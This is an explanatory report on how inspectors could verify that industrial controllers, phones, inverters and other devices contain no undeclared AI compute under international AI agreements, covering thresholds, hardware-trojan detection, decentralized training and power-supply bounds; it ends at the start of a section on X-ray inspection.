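# Verifying that deployed devices do not contain undeclared AI compute

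## What inspectors would be looking for, and why absence is hard to prove

Undeclared AI compute is hardware that can run or train AI models above an agreed threshold and that its owner has not reported. Many proposed international agreements on AI would limit or monitor the chips that AI needs. Most of these chips are in data centres, but others are in ordinary equipment such as cars, phones, cameras, network switches and factory machines, and an agreement that ignored them would leave a gap. Verification means that one side, the inspecting party, checks whether the other, the inspected party, is keeping to the agreement.

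An inspector might have to check a shipment of industrial controllers, the small computers that run conveyor belts, pumps and robot arms. The declaration lists 5,000 units, each with an ordinary processor and no AI hardware. The inspector has to say whether any of them contains an undeclared AI processor.

The hardware in this invented shipment exists. Siemens' 2018 press release *Artificial Intelligence for Simatic* announced a plug-in module for the company's S7-1500 controllers containing an Intel Myriad X, a chip with a dedicated accelerator for neural networks. An accelerator is a chip, or part of one, that does the matrix arithmetic of AI quickly. The module runs pictures or sound through a trained network that the user supplies on an SD card. Without the card, an inspector who switched the module on would see no AI at work, even though the accelerator was still there. The inspector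 would also learn little from the module's exterior, which the trade magazine Drives & Controls remarked was bland in *Module adds AI to industrial controls and I/O*. A reseller, Turll, lists the chip's power draw as 2 to 3 watts at most, about what a small LED lamp uses.

### Why an agreement would target hardware

AI systems are made of data, algorithms and computing power, and only computing power is a physical thing that people can count, seal or switch off. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes computing power easier to control than the other two. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists it among the most promising places to check what AI developers do.

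*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used in leading AI chips, one firm (ASML) builds the lithography machines, and one (TSMC) fabricates almost all advanced logic. Because so few firms are involved, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Searching is also getting harder, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, which makes each site smaller and harder to notice.

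All of this reasoning is about high-end chips. The *Summary* of the same work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts most general-purpose processors and most graphics chips outside data centres below the level that needs monitoring, at least for now, and adds that states will have to adjust this threshold as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips and general-purpose processors from their analysis, but note that such hardware would come into scope as better algorithms need less compute for the same capability and new training methods work with slower connections between machines. The controller in the example is therefore at the edge of what the literature covers, and these trends are bringing it closer to being in scope.

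Governments have begun to discuss the wider subject. In July 2026, according to the policy institute IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the US–China talks on AI that came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and lists verification and access among the concerns that could disrupt them. In late November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. That same week, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by a group with both Chinese and Western members, described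 the available verification mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

### Two questions, one harder than the other

Every inspection regime checks whether a declaration is true and whether it is complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls these correctness and completeness in its training slides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides AI verification into confirming that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. The paper counts "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" among the hidden ones.

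For the controllers, verifying correctness is fairly simple. An inspector opens some units and looks for the processor listed in the declaration. To verify completeness, the inspector must also check everything else inside the units for undeclared compute.

The IAEA has acknowledged that, until Iraq's clandestine weapons programme came to light in the early 1990s, nuclear safeguards had limited means of checking whether states' declarations were complete. This still takes longer than verifying the material that states declare. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports on 137 states that had accepted both the standard safeguards agreement and an additional protocol giving inspectors more information and access. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use for 75 of them. For 61, it could conclude this only for the declared material,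 because it was still evaluating whether there was any other.

Harack and colleagues trace the difficulty to an asymmetry in the burden of proof. A state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but it can only support a claim to lack one with evidence that makes the claim more believable. The logically complete method is proof by exhaustion, which means examining every place the thing could be. One hidden accelerator is enough to show that a shipment contains undeclared compute, but finding none in a controller clears only that controller, and only as far as the inspector looked.

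The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how likely the test was to detect hidden accelerators. Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a shipment contains them. The test flags 90% of shipments that contain them (its detection probability) and 5% of those that don't (its false alarm rate). By Bayes' rule, a clean result lowers the 10% chance to about 1.2%. If the test detected only half of the shipments with hidden accelerators, a clean result would lower it to about 5.5%. If the cheater has hidden the accelerators where the test cannot detect them, the inspector learns nothing from a clean result and may not realize it.

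These quantities were missing when Reuters reported in 2025 that US officials had found undocumented communication devices inside some Chinese-made solar inverters, the units that turn a panel's output into usable current. According to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), the report increased European worries, and the European Commission then barred EU funds from paying for such inverters, though installed ones may keep running. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo". Reuters could not establish how many inverters the officials had examined. Finding two such devices in ten inverters would suggest a far more common problem than finding two in ten thousand, and we could infer little from either result about inverters nobody has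 opened.

Harack and colleagues describe ways to reduce this problem. Inspectors can base verification on declarations, which are concrete claims they can check, and search in parallel for omissions and inconsistencies. With a full parts list for the controller, an inspector can compare the board against the list instead of trying to establish that it contains no AI hardware. Any chip on the board that is missing from the list is a discrepancy, whatever it does.

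The supply of compute is also finite, so the more of it the parties can account for, the less is left over for cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. They expect that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips untraced, which gives a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. Harack and colleagues point out that secret production would make such an estimate unreliable. The estimate also doesn't cover the controllers, because a 3-watt chip in a factory module is not a frontier AI chip.

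### The parts of a device, from the outside in

An inspector checking every possible hiding place in a controller starts with the case, which hides the other parts but also limits how much can fit inside and how much heat can escape. The inspector then checks the power supply, which converts the incoming current to the low voltages that electronics need. Its rating limits the power that all the parts together can draw for long. The circuit board carries the chips and the copper tracks between them. An accelerator added to the board needs space, power and a data connection, and often its own memory chips.

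The component people usually call a chip is a package, a plastic or ceramic housing with metal contacts. The printing on top names the part, but a forger can print any name there. Inside the package are one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Each die is divided into functional blocks, such as processor cores, memory and radio circuits. In phones, laptops and cameras, one of these blocks is now often a neural processing unit (NPU), a small AI accelerator that shares the silicon with the other blocks.

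The number of parts to inspect grows quickly as inspectors look deeper into each device. If each of the 5,000 controllers has forty packages on its board, the shipment contains 200,000 packages and at least as many dies. Inspection also becomes more expensive. Opening the case takes only a screwdriver, but examining the blocks on a die takes a laboratory and often ruins the chip.

### Hardware trojans and the methods for finding them

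Most of what engineers know about finding concealed functions in chips comes from work on hardware trojans. A hardware trojan is a hidden, deliberate change to a chip or circuit board that adds or alters a function. It typically has a trigger, such as a rare pattern of inputs, and a payload, which is what the circuit does once triggered. The payload might leak a key or disable the chip.

The field grew out of American defence worries about outsourced manufacturing. In *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned that chip production was moving abroad and that "Trojan horses" might turn up in the circuits of military systems. The board wrote that "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication" and judged that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect them.

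An appendix gives some of the reasoning, in a slide that Randy Goodall of the industry consortium SEMATECH presented in 2004. He thought non-destructive tests were unlikely to succeed. Imaging would have to resolve single transistors and layers through the package, and removing the package would help only a little. He compared testing by signals to the travelling salesman problem, in which the number of possibilities grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. For example, a circuit with 64 input lines can receive 2⁶⁴ different patterns, about 18 billion billion, and a tester that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to get through them once. Even that test would miss a trigger that requires a particular sequence of patterns.

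The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, took up the problem with a three-year programme, whose first contracts Defense Industry Daily dates to late 2007. *Building trust into integrated circuits* (Defense One, 2008) reported that the task was to find out whether a chip could do anything beyond its design, and that most of the tools for this did not exist. This is the completeness question applied to a single chip. According to DARPA's *TRUST* page, the programme made it measurable by having researchers look for any change to the chip, harmful or not, and scoring them on detection probability against false alarms. Each one-year phase required them to check more transistors in less time, while missing fewer changes and wrongly rejecting fewer good chips.

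Treating every change to a chip as suspicious only works if you know what the unchanged chip looks like. That requires a golden reference, which is a chip or design file known to be genuine. A defence ministry that ordered the chip has the design file, but an inspector examining another country's controllers may have only what the inspected party chooses to hand over, so much of the research on hardware trojans is less useful to the inspector.

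Being an outsider also limits which methods an inspector can use. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) sorts the techniques into imaging, checks on the design before manufacture, sensors built into the chip, and statistical screening of electrical measurements. Design checks and built-in sensors need the chip designer's help, so an outsider cannot count on them. He can still measure side channels, the physical by-products of computing such as power draw, heat, timing and electromagnetic emission. He can also image the chip's interior, which the same paper considers best suited to a small number of suspect devices, and run functional tests, which check whether the chip gives the expected outputs for chosen inputs. *Quantum Trojan Insertion* (2025), which reviews trojans in ordinary silicon chips before turning to quantum circuits,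 notes that trojans able to lie dormant or imitate legitimate functions remain very difficult to detect.

### The difference in size

The inspector has one apparent advantage over the trojan hunter, which is that useful AI compute cannot be made as small as a trojan. A trojan can be a few logic gates on a die that holds billions of transistors. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) covers trojans at the level of standard cells, the ready-made circuits of a handful of transistors from which designers assemble a chip. A neural network with 7 billion parameters, by contrast, fills 14 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and 3.5 gigabytes even at half a byte. The arithmetic needs rows of multipliers, which take up silicon, and running them draws power that leaves the device as heat. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for data centres come to about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent,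 the computing power of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. A sealed controller the size of a paperback would overheat if it drew that much power.

Hidden AI hardware may be much easier to find than a trojan, but there are reasons to doubt that this holds everywhere. The Siemens module's chip draws 2 to 3 watts, and a controller can easily supply that power and shed the heat. Judged by power alone, 330 to 500 of these chips would match one H100-equivalent, though this is a crude measure because chips differ in efficiency. That many would fit comfortably into one shipment.

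Smaller data centres are also harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000, the chillers resemble those on hospitals and hotels, and at 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. They cite a satellite image classifier that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

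The size argument also works best against only one kind of cheating, adding an extra AI chip to a device. It helps less when a declared chip can do more than its owner admits, because the inspector expects to find that chip. It may not help at all against many ordinary devices working together, since none of them needs to look unusual. How much the argument helps in practice depends first on how small a processor the agreement covers.

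## Deciding what counts as AI compute in a device

NPUs are now so common that an agreement covering every device with any AI hardware would cover a large share of the world's electronics. Microsoft, for example, requires every Copilot+ laptop to have an NPU that can do at least 40 trillion operations per second. Inspectors would spend their time confirming the presence of hardware that manufacturers already advertise. The parties therefore have to agree on a minimum amount of computing power for a device to count.

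The right limit on computing power depends on what it is meant to prevent. One concern is hidden training capacity, meaning enough undeclared hardware to train a powerful new model, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Another is a hidden ability in a single device, such as a drone that can follow a target by itself or a camera that recognizes faces, which can take very little. A limit high enough to exclude ordinary phones will also exclude the drone.

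### What a rule could measure

The usual measure of a chip's compute is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. That number depends on the precision, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. A typical AI chip does about twice as many operations per second when each number has half as many bits. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. When Apple introduced its A17 Pro phone chip in 2023, it gave the NPU's speed as nearly 35 trillion operations per second without stating the precision. On paper, matching an H100 would take about 57 of these NPUs if Apple's figure is for 8-bit operations, or about 28 if it is for 16-bit operations.

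Chips run faster when they work with lower-precision numbers, so US export rules multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. The result, called total processing performance, is about 15,800 for an H100 at either 8-bit or 16-bit precision. In October 2023 the US restricted exports to China of chips that score 4,800 or more, which is about 0.3 H100-equivalents. The rule covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, so speed alone does not separate consumer hardware from AI hardware very well.

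Measuring speed alone also ignores memory, and a model has to fit in memory before a chip can run it efficiently. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists clusters of chips that all come to just under 16 H100-equivalents. One has 17 Google TPU v6e chips and 544 gigabytes of memory, while another has 50 older Nvidia A100 chips and 4,000 gigabytes. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so they rate the two clusters as about equal, although the A100s can hold a model about seven times larger. A limit on memory alone would catch ordinary database servers, which can have a terabyte or more but are no use for training. Counting only the memory attached to accelerators can avoid this, but in a phone the NPU shares its memory with the rest of the device.

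Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, matters most for running an existing model. A language model typically reads through all its parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory could be good at running models and still look weak when measured in H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) ranks memory below operations per second. That is reasonable for a draft agreement mainly about training, but it would be a poor choice for one about using models.

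Finally, a rule could be based on the speed of the links between chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and in *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) put the speed of links inside a data-centre server at hundreds of gigabytes per second. Generating text needs far less bandwidth. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests capping links at around 100 kilobytes per second, which would still allow AI that only outputs text.

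Developers can adapt to slower links. Nvidia slowed the links on some of its chips to satisfy earlier US export rules, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on those chips. Avraham and colleagues describe how DeepSeek divided the work so that the chips needed to communicate less. A limit on links also doesn't restrict a device that works alone.

### Thresholds in actual proposals

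Most laws with AI compute thresholds base them on the total floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. An inspector examining a device can't apply these thresholds, because they measure what someone does with hardware over months.

Thresholds for hardware are rarer, and most have been very high. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on data centres capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. It applied only to data centres with fast internal networks. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the minimum network speed as 100 gigabits per second, while Rahman, who also draws on the rule proposed to implement the order, gives 300. Baker and colleagues limit their study of verification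 to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. No device a person could carry comes near these levels.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, sets much lower thresholds. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². To enforce this, it would move every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Smaller clusters could stay where they are, unmonitored. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together over a network, or if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second.

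The number 16 is based on computing time. With 8-bit arithmetic and half the theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues think even this limit would be hard to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, but they say the limit might have to fall to 8.

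The limit originally applied only to arithmetic. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this left a loophole for clusters with a lot of memory, like the 50 A100s. The institute added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and a cluster that exceeds either limit now counts.

The draft's treatment of consumer hardware is less clear. Its definition of AI chips includes NPUs, but its commentary states that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. The commentary relies instead on a limit on a cluster's total capacity to exclude ordinary owners, and a few old games consoles would not exceed that limit. Under the draft, states would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and the entry for a single H100 in the timetable for registering clusters is "never".

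Phones in bulk could exceed the memory limit, because chips in the same place count as one cluster. If each phone has 8 gigabytes of memory, just over 160 would be enough, and a large shop could have that many in its stockroom. MIRI describes the limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind used in data-centre chips, and on that reading phones add nothing to the total. But the draft refers to "accelerator memory", which could include the memory that a phone's NPU uses. The parties would need to agree on which memory counts before inspectors visit a warehouse.

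The 5,000 industrial controllers raise the opposite problem. Intel rates the neural accelerator in the Myriad X at about 1 trillion operations per second. If every controller secretly contained one, the shipment would total 2.5 H100-equivalents if the rating is for 8-bit operations, or 5 if it is for 16-bit. Both totals are below the draft's limit, so the undeclared accelerators would be a violation only if the agreement had a much lower limit for individual devices or required owners to declare accelerators of any size.

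### How many phones make one H100

The main worry about consumer hardware is that someone could combine millions of devices into a hidden supercomputer. The comparison below uses a phone with the speed Apple gave for the A17 Pro, assumed to be for 8-bit operations. The phone has the memory bandwidth of a 64-bit connection to current phone memory and an internet link of 60 megabits per second, a typical consumer upload speed according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

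| | One phone | One H100 | Phones per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 8-bit (trillion operations per second) | 35 | 1,980 | 57 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 8 | 80 | 10 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 77 | 3,350 | 44 |
| Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 0.0075 | 450 | 60,000 |

A few dozen phones equal a data-centre chip on the first three measures but fall behind on the link, which matters a great deal for training.

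Suppose 57 phones train a model with 500 million parameters. This is about the largest model that fits in a phone's memory, because training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter. In the simplest method, each phone holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, and the phones combine their results before the next step. If a step covers a million tokens and the phones reach 30% of their rated speed, the arithmetic takes about 5 seconds. Exchanging the results at 32 bits per parameter takes about 9 minutes, so the phones would be idle 99% of the time.

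DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the waiting by letting each copy of the model train alone for many steps before the copies are averaged. With 500 steps between exchanges, the phones would train for 42 minutes and then communicate for 9, so they would spend about 82% of their time training. However, the copies drift apart, and the averaged model learns less from the same amount of arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If the same trend continues, 57 copies lose a little over half. After both losses, the 57 phones would do the work of about 0.4 of an H100.

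Manufacturers design NPUs to run models rather than train them, and many NPUs lack operations that training needs. Scher and Thiergart think a highly competent adversary could probably work around these gaps, though training would be slower. Phones also can't run at full speed for long without overheating.

More phones would not solve the problem of memory. A model with 500 million parameters would have to train on more than 300 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft agreement's ban begins. Rahman notes that developers have not yet assembled even tens of trillions of unique tokens from the open web. To train a larger model, the phones would have to split it between them and communicate during every training step.

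Running a finished model is much easier to spread across phones, because each phone can hold its own copy and work independently. With a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 3.5 gigabytes, the phone's memory bandwidth would allow about 22 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. An H100 could produce about 950 per second for one user, and its overall advantage is larger because it can serve many users each time it reads the parameters.

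Connected devices can also jointly run a model too large for any one of them. BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer project, splits models across consumer graphics cards over the internet. It reports up to 6 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is slow but fast enough for a chatbot.

### What training over the internet has achieved

Graphics cards are much better suited to training AI models than phones are, and people have already used them to train models of a useful size. In July 2026, Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research reported a 40-day training run, open to anyone, that produced Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The run used 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

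The system divides the model into seven stages and gives each machine only one, so no machine needs enough memory for the whole model. It compresses the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines that hold the same stage average a small part of their parameters in the background. For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a centralized run on H100s would have, and the model's quality was close to that of a centralized reference run.

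The reported throughput implies that the pool had about 40 H100-equivalents at a time and did the work of about 26. Under the draft agreement, machines that work together over a network count as one cluster, so this public experiment would have had to run in a declared facility. The whole run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above the draft's monitoring threshold and about a fortieth of its threshold for a ban. Because the model was divided into stages, a single seized machine would contain only a fragment of it, which would limit what an inspector could learn.

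*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger run, also open to anyone, that produced a 72-billion-parameter model. The model performed about as well as centralized models of similar size, although differences in training data make the comparison loose. According to Rahman, the run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the amount the draft would ban.

People disagree about how much further this can go. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading centralized runs, but were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the centralized runs. It expected technical obstacles to matter less than the difficulty of gathering enough hardware, and doubted that internet runs would catch up this decade. For comparison, the volunteer protein-simulation project Folding@home peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.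 A hundred days at that rate would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4.

A violator could buy data-centre chips and spread them over many sites instead of relying on volunteers. Rahman simulated an organization doing this, with each site below the draft's original limit of 16 H100-equivalents and an internet connection of only 100 megabits per second. In two years, the organization could pass 10²⁴ FLOP with two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with 34 sites and $31 million, and 10²⁶ with 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. The 10²⁵ run was about three times as expensive as it would have been at a single site.

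In the larger runs, the violator trains a small model for too long, because each site can hold only a limited model. The 10²⁶ run would therefore produce a model no better than one from an efficient centralized run of about 2 × 10²⁵. The larger results are also less certain, because the simulator extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with thousands. The 10²⁴ result, with only two sites, depends least on this extrapolation and matters most for the draft agreement. The sites in the 10²⁵ run would exceed the new memory limit. Rahman estimates that complying with that limit would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

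### Why hide compute in devices at all

The obvious alternative is a hidden data centre, where the chips can have fast links, proper cooling and a small, trusted staff, but a large one is conspicuous. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 20,000 H100s, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run in two years, would draw about 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much, and satellites can readily detect a facility that draws about a third of it.

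A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes, and around 943,000 commercial buildings in the US use that much or more on average. Parshall finds that a cluster with its own electricity meter would still stand out, because it runs day and night and most businesses don't. Utilities have caught sites of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing electricity at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power it sent down each line with the power its meters recorded. But utilities can't directly pick out a cluster this way if it shares a meter with a much larger customer, such as a factory.

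Hiding compute in devices has to offer something that these sites don't. What it offers depends on which of three methods the violator uses.

An added accelerator is an extra AI chip that the violator puts into a device that doesn't need one. Chips that stay in these devices would be of little use for training because they would be short of power and cooling and have poor links to each other. Smuggling is a more plausible use. A network switch or an industrial cabinet could carry a few H100s past customs, and the violator could then move them to a hidden data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so there is plenty of demand for ways to move chips. Adding an accelerator is also a natural way to give one device a secret ability.

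An understated chip is one that the violator declares with a falsely low performance figure, so nothing has to be physically hidden. If a manufacturer declared a chip at 0.2 H100-equivalents and its real capacity was 0.4, an owner could put 80 of them in one room and appear to have 16 H100-equivalents, exactly the limit, while really having 32. The owner could also put thousands of them in a declared data centre, with all the power and fast links that training needs. For a state that designs its own chips, this may be better than a secret building. It is also fragile, because designers and engineers would know about it, and one chip that exceeded its declared performance would cast doubt on every other chip of the same model.

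When a violator pools devices, each device is legal and works as declared. The violation is in the software that makes them work together. The violator doesn't have to buy or hide any chips, since other people may own the devices and pay for their electricity. A company that controls software updates for millions of phones or cars could in principle use them without the owners' knowledge. The violator may also be able to hide among legitimate pools. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports on companies trying to build a business out of such pools, though their profits are unproven.

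Pooled phones are so inefficient for training that anyone able to buy a few hundred data-centre chips would do better to spread them over a few dozen small sites. Training on pooled graphics cards is more practical, as Pluralis-8B shows, and pooling devices to run existing models is more practical still.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that small data centres are not much of a loophole either, because few companies could afford to build many of them and governments can watch what those companies buy. The argument is stronger for runs that cost billions than for the two-site run at $1.6 million, which many organizations could afford. It also depends on the government wanting to catch the violator, but under an international agreement the violator may be the government itself.

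### What a single device can do

A hidden ability does not require compute on this scale. DJI's Phantom 4 drone, released in 2016, avoided obstacles and followed people using the Myriad 2, an earlier chip from the same family as the one in the Siemens module. Such a chip provides about a thousandth of an H100-equivalent or less. Any limit low enough to cover it would also cover nearly every new phone, so an agreement meant to address such abilities would have to regulate functions or forbid accelerators in particular types of equipment. The draft agreement does neither. Its commentary treats image recognition as obviously safe, and its text allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles.

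A camera with an internet connection can send its pictures to a hidden data centre that recognizes the faces, and an inspector who took the camera apart would correctly report that it contained no AI hardware. A hidden data centre cannot replace the accelerator in a drone that has to work without a radio link.

Language models now fit in single devices too. At half a byte per parameter, Pluralis-8B would take up 4.3 gigabytes and fit in the memory of a good phone. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, to run in 16 gigabytes, the memory of many consumer graphics cards. The company rated it about level with o3-mini, one of its leading reasoning models at the start of that year. Covenant-72B would need about 36 gigabytes, slightly more than the largest gaming card of 2025 holds, so two cards could run it.

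A limit on training hardware doesn't limit what people can do with a model once it exists. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's larger model, gpt-oss-120B, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the level at which their agreement would ban training. But the model runs on one H100, and the agreement would let anyone own 16 times that much hardware without registering it. They acknowledge that their agreement focuses on training and that controlling the use of existing models would take more invasive measures. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that laptops might need monitoring if small models became dangerous enough.

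Progress in software also weakens any fixed limit on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 5 after one year and 0.6 (roughly two RTX 4090 cards) after three to keep the same protection. After a little more than six years, it would fall to the level of a single phone. Their draft bans research into more efficient training partly for this reason. They doubt that monitoring consumer computers would be possible, let alone desirable.

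New hardware has a similar effect because it fits the same capacity into less space. One air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips already amounts to about 18 H100-equivalents by Parshall's figures, so a single server can now exceed the draft's limit.

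## Examining the whole device: power limits, X-rays and opening the case

An inspector would normally start with the quickest check of a suspect device, reading the power supply's rating and looking at the cooling, which takes minutes. An X-ray takes minutes to hours and leaves the device intact. Opening the case and identifying every chip can take an engineer days, and the device may not work afterwards.

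All three checks are mainly useful against an added accelerator, because understated chips and pooled devices involve no undeclared parts.

### How much computing the power supply allows

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so the power available to a device limits how much computing it can sustain:

maximum operations per second = available power in watts × operations per joule

A watt is one joule per second. The calculation should use the most operations per joule that a violator could achieve, because a lower figure would underestimate how much the device could compute. Nvidia rates its B200 data-centre chip at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 1,000 watts, or 4.5 trillion operations per joule. The H100 performs about 2.8 trillion per joule, and the Myriad X in the Siemens module at most 0.5 trillion. The examples below assume 10 trillion, a little over twice the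 B200's figure, to allow for newer chips. At that efficiency, one H100-equivalent needs about 200 watts.

A typical home router comes with a 12-volt, 2-amp adapter, which supplies 24 watts. Routing uses perhaps 10 watts, but even if all 24 went to a hidden chip, the chip could do no more than 240 trillion operations per second, or 0.12 H100-equivalents.

The router's cooling implies a similar limit on its power. A closed box without a fan sheds roughly 10 watts per square metre for every degree its surface is warmer than the room. A router measuring 25 by 18 by 4 centimetres has a surface of about 0.12 square metres, so at 20 degrees above room temperature it sheds about 25 watts. Much more power than that would make it noticeably hot.

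The bound is tight for the router because its only power source is a small adapter that the manufacturer sized to the router's needs. The inspector should still test the adapter with an electrical load, since an adapter can deliver more power than its label lists. The inspector should also check that none of the network ports accepts power, because the newest standard for sending power over network cables provides up to about 71 watts. A hidden battery could support a short burst of computing but would not raise the limit on sustained power.

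A home solar inverter handles far more power. A 5-kilowatt inverter could run at most 25 H100-equivalents if it used all of its power for computing. The owner would notice if it delivered no electricity, but might not notice a 1% loss, which is less than dust on the panels can cause. In full sun, that 1% is 50 watts, enough for 0.25 H100-equivalents. Cooling would not prevent this, because an inverter that converts 97% of its input into usable current already sheds about 150 watts of heat at full output. At night, when its heat sink is idle, a modified inverter could draw the same 150 watts from the grid.

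Solar farm inverters are larger still. A 300-kilowatt inverter could power up to 15 H100-equivalents with 1% of its output, just below the limit of 16 in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

An electric car on an 11-kilowatt home charger could in principle power 56 H100-equivalents, and its liquid cooling system can remove several kilowatts of heat. Away from the charger, a full 75-kilowatt-hour battery holds 270 million joules, enough for at most 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, about a quarter of the training compute at which the draft agreement's monitoring begins. Smaller amounts of compute are easier to hide. Some parked cars already draw a few hundred watts to keep their cameras running, so an extra 200 watts would not look unusual.

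| Device and power source | Watts | H100-equivalents at the B200's efficiency | H100-equivalents at 10 trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home router, whole adapter | 24 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Home inverter, 1% of output | 50 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Home inverter, all output | 5,000 | 11 | 25 |
| Solar-farm inverter, 1% of output | 3,000 | 7 | 15 |
| Electric car, home charger | 11,000 | 25 | 56 |

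The bound is loose for the inverter and the car because their declared functions involve thousands of watts, and an accelerator needs only a small fraction of that. An inspector could tighten the bound by measuring where the power goes while the device runs.

Even the router's tight bound is useful only if the agreement's threshold is high enough. The bound rules out an H100 in a single router, but not a chip as small as the one in DJI's drone.

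The bounds for individual devices add up across a shipment. If each of the 5,000 industrial controllers has a 25-watt supply, the shipment's theoretical maximum is about 630 H100-equivalents, roughly 40 times the draft agreement's limit. If the controllers contain Myriad X chips, the total is at most 5, but an inspector who knows only the power rating can't rule out the higher figure.

Comparing a device with its competitors may reveal more than the bound does. If other manufacturers' controllers do the same job with a 10-watt supply and no fan, a 60-watt supply and a fan need an explanation. It may be innocent, because engineers often choose oversized supplies to make equipment last longer or to leave room for plug-in modules. An odd power supply is a reason to look inside but weak evidence of cheating.

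### X-raying the closed device

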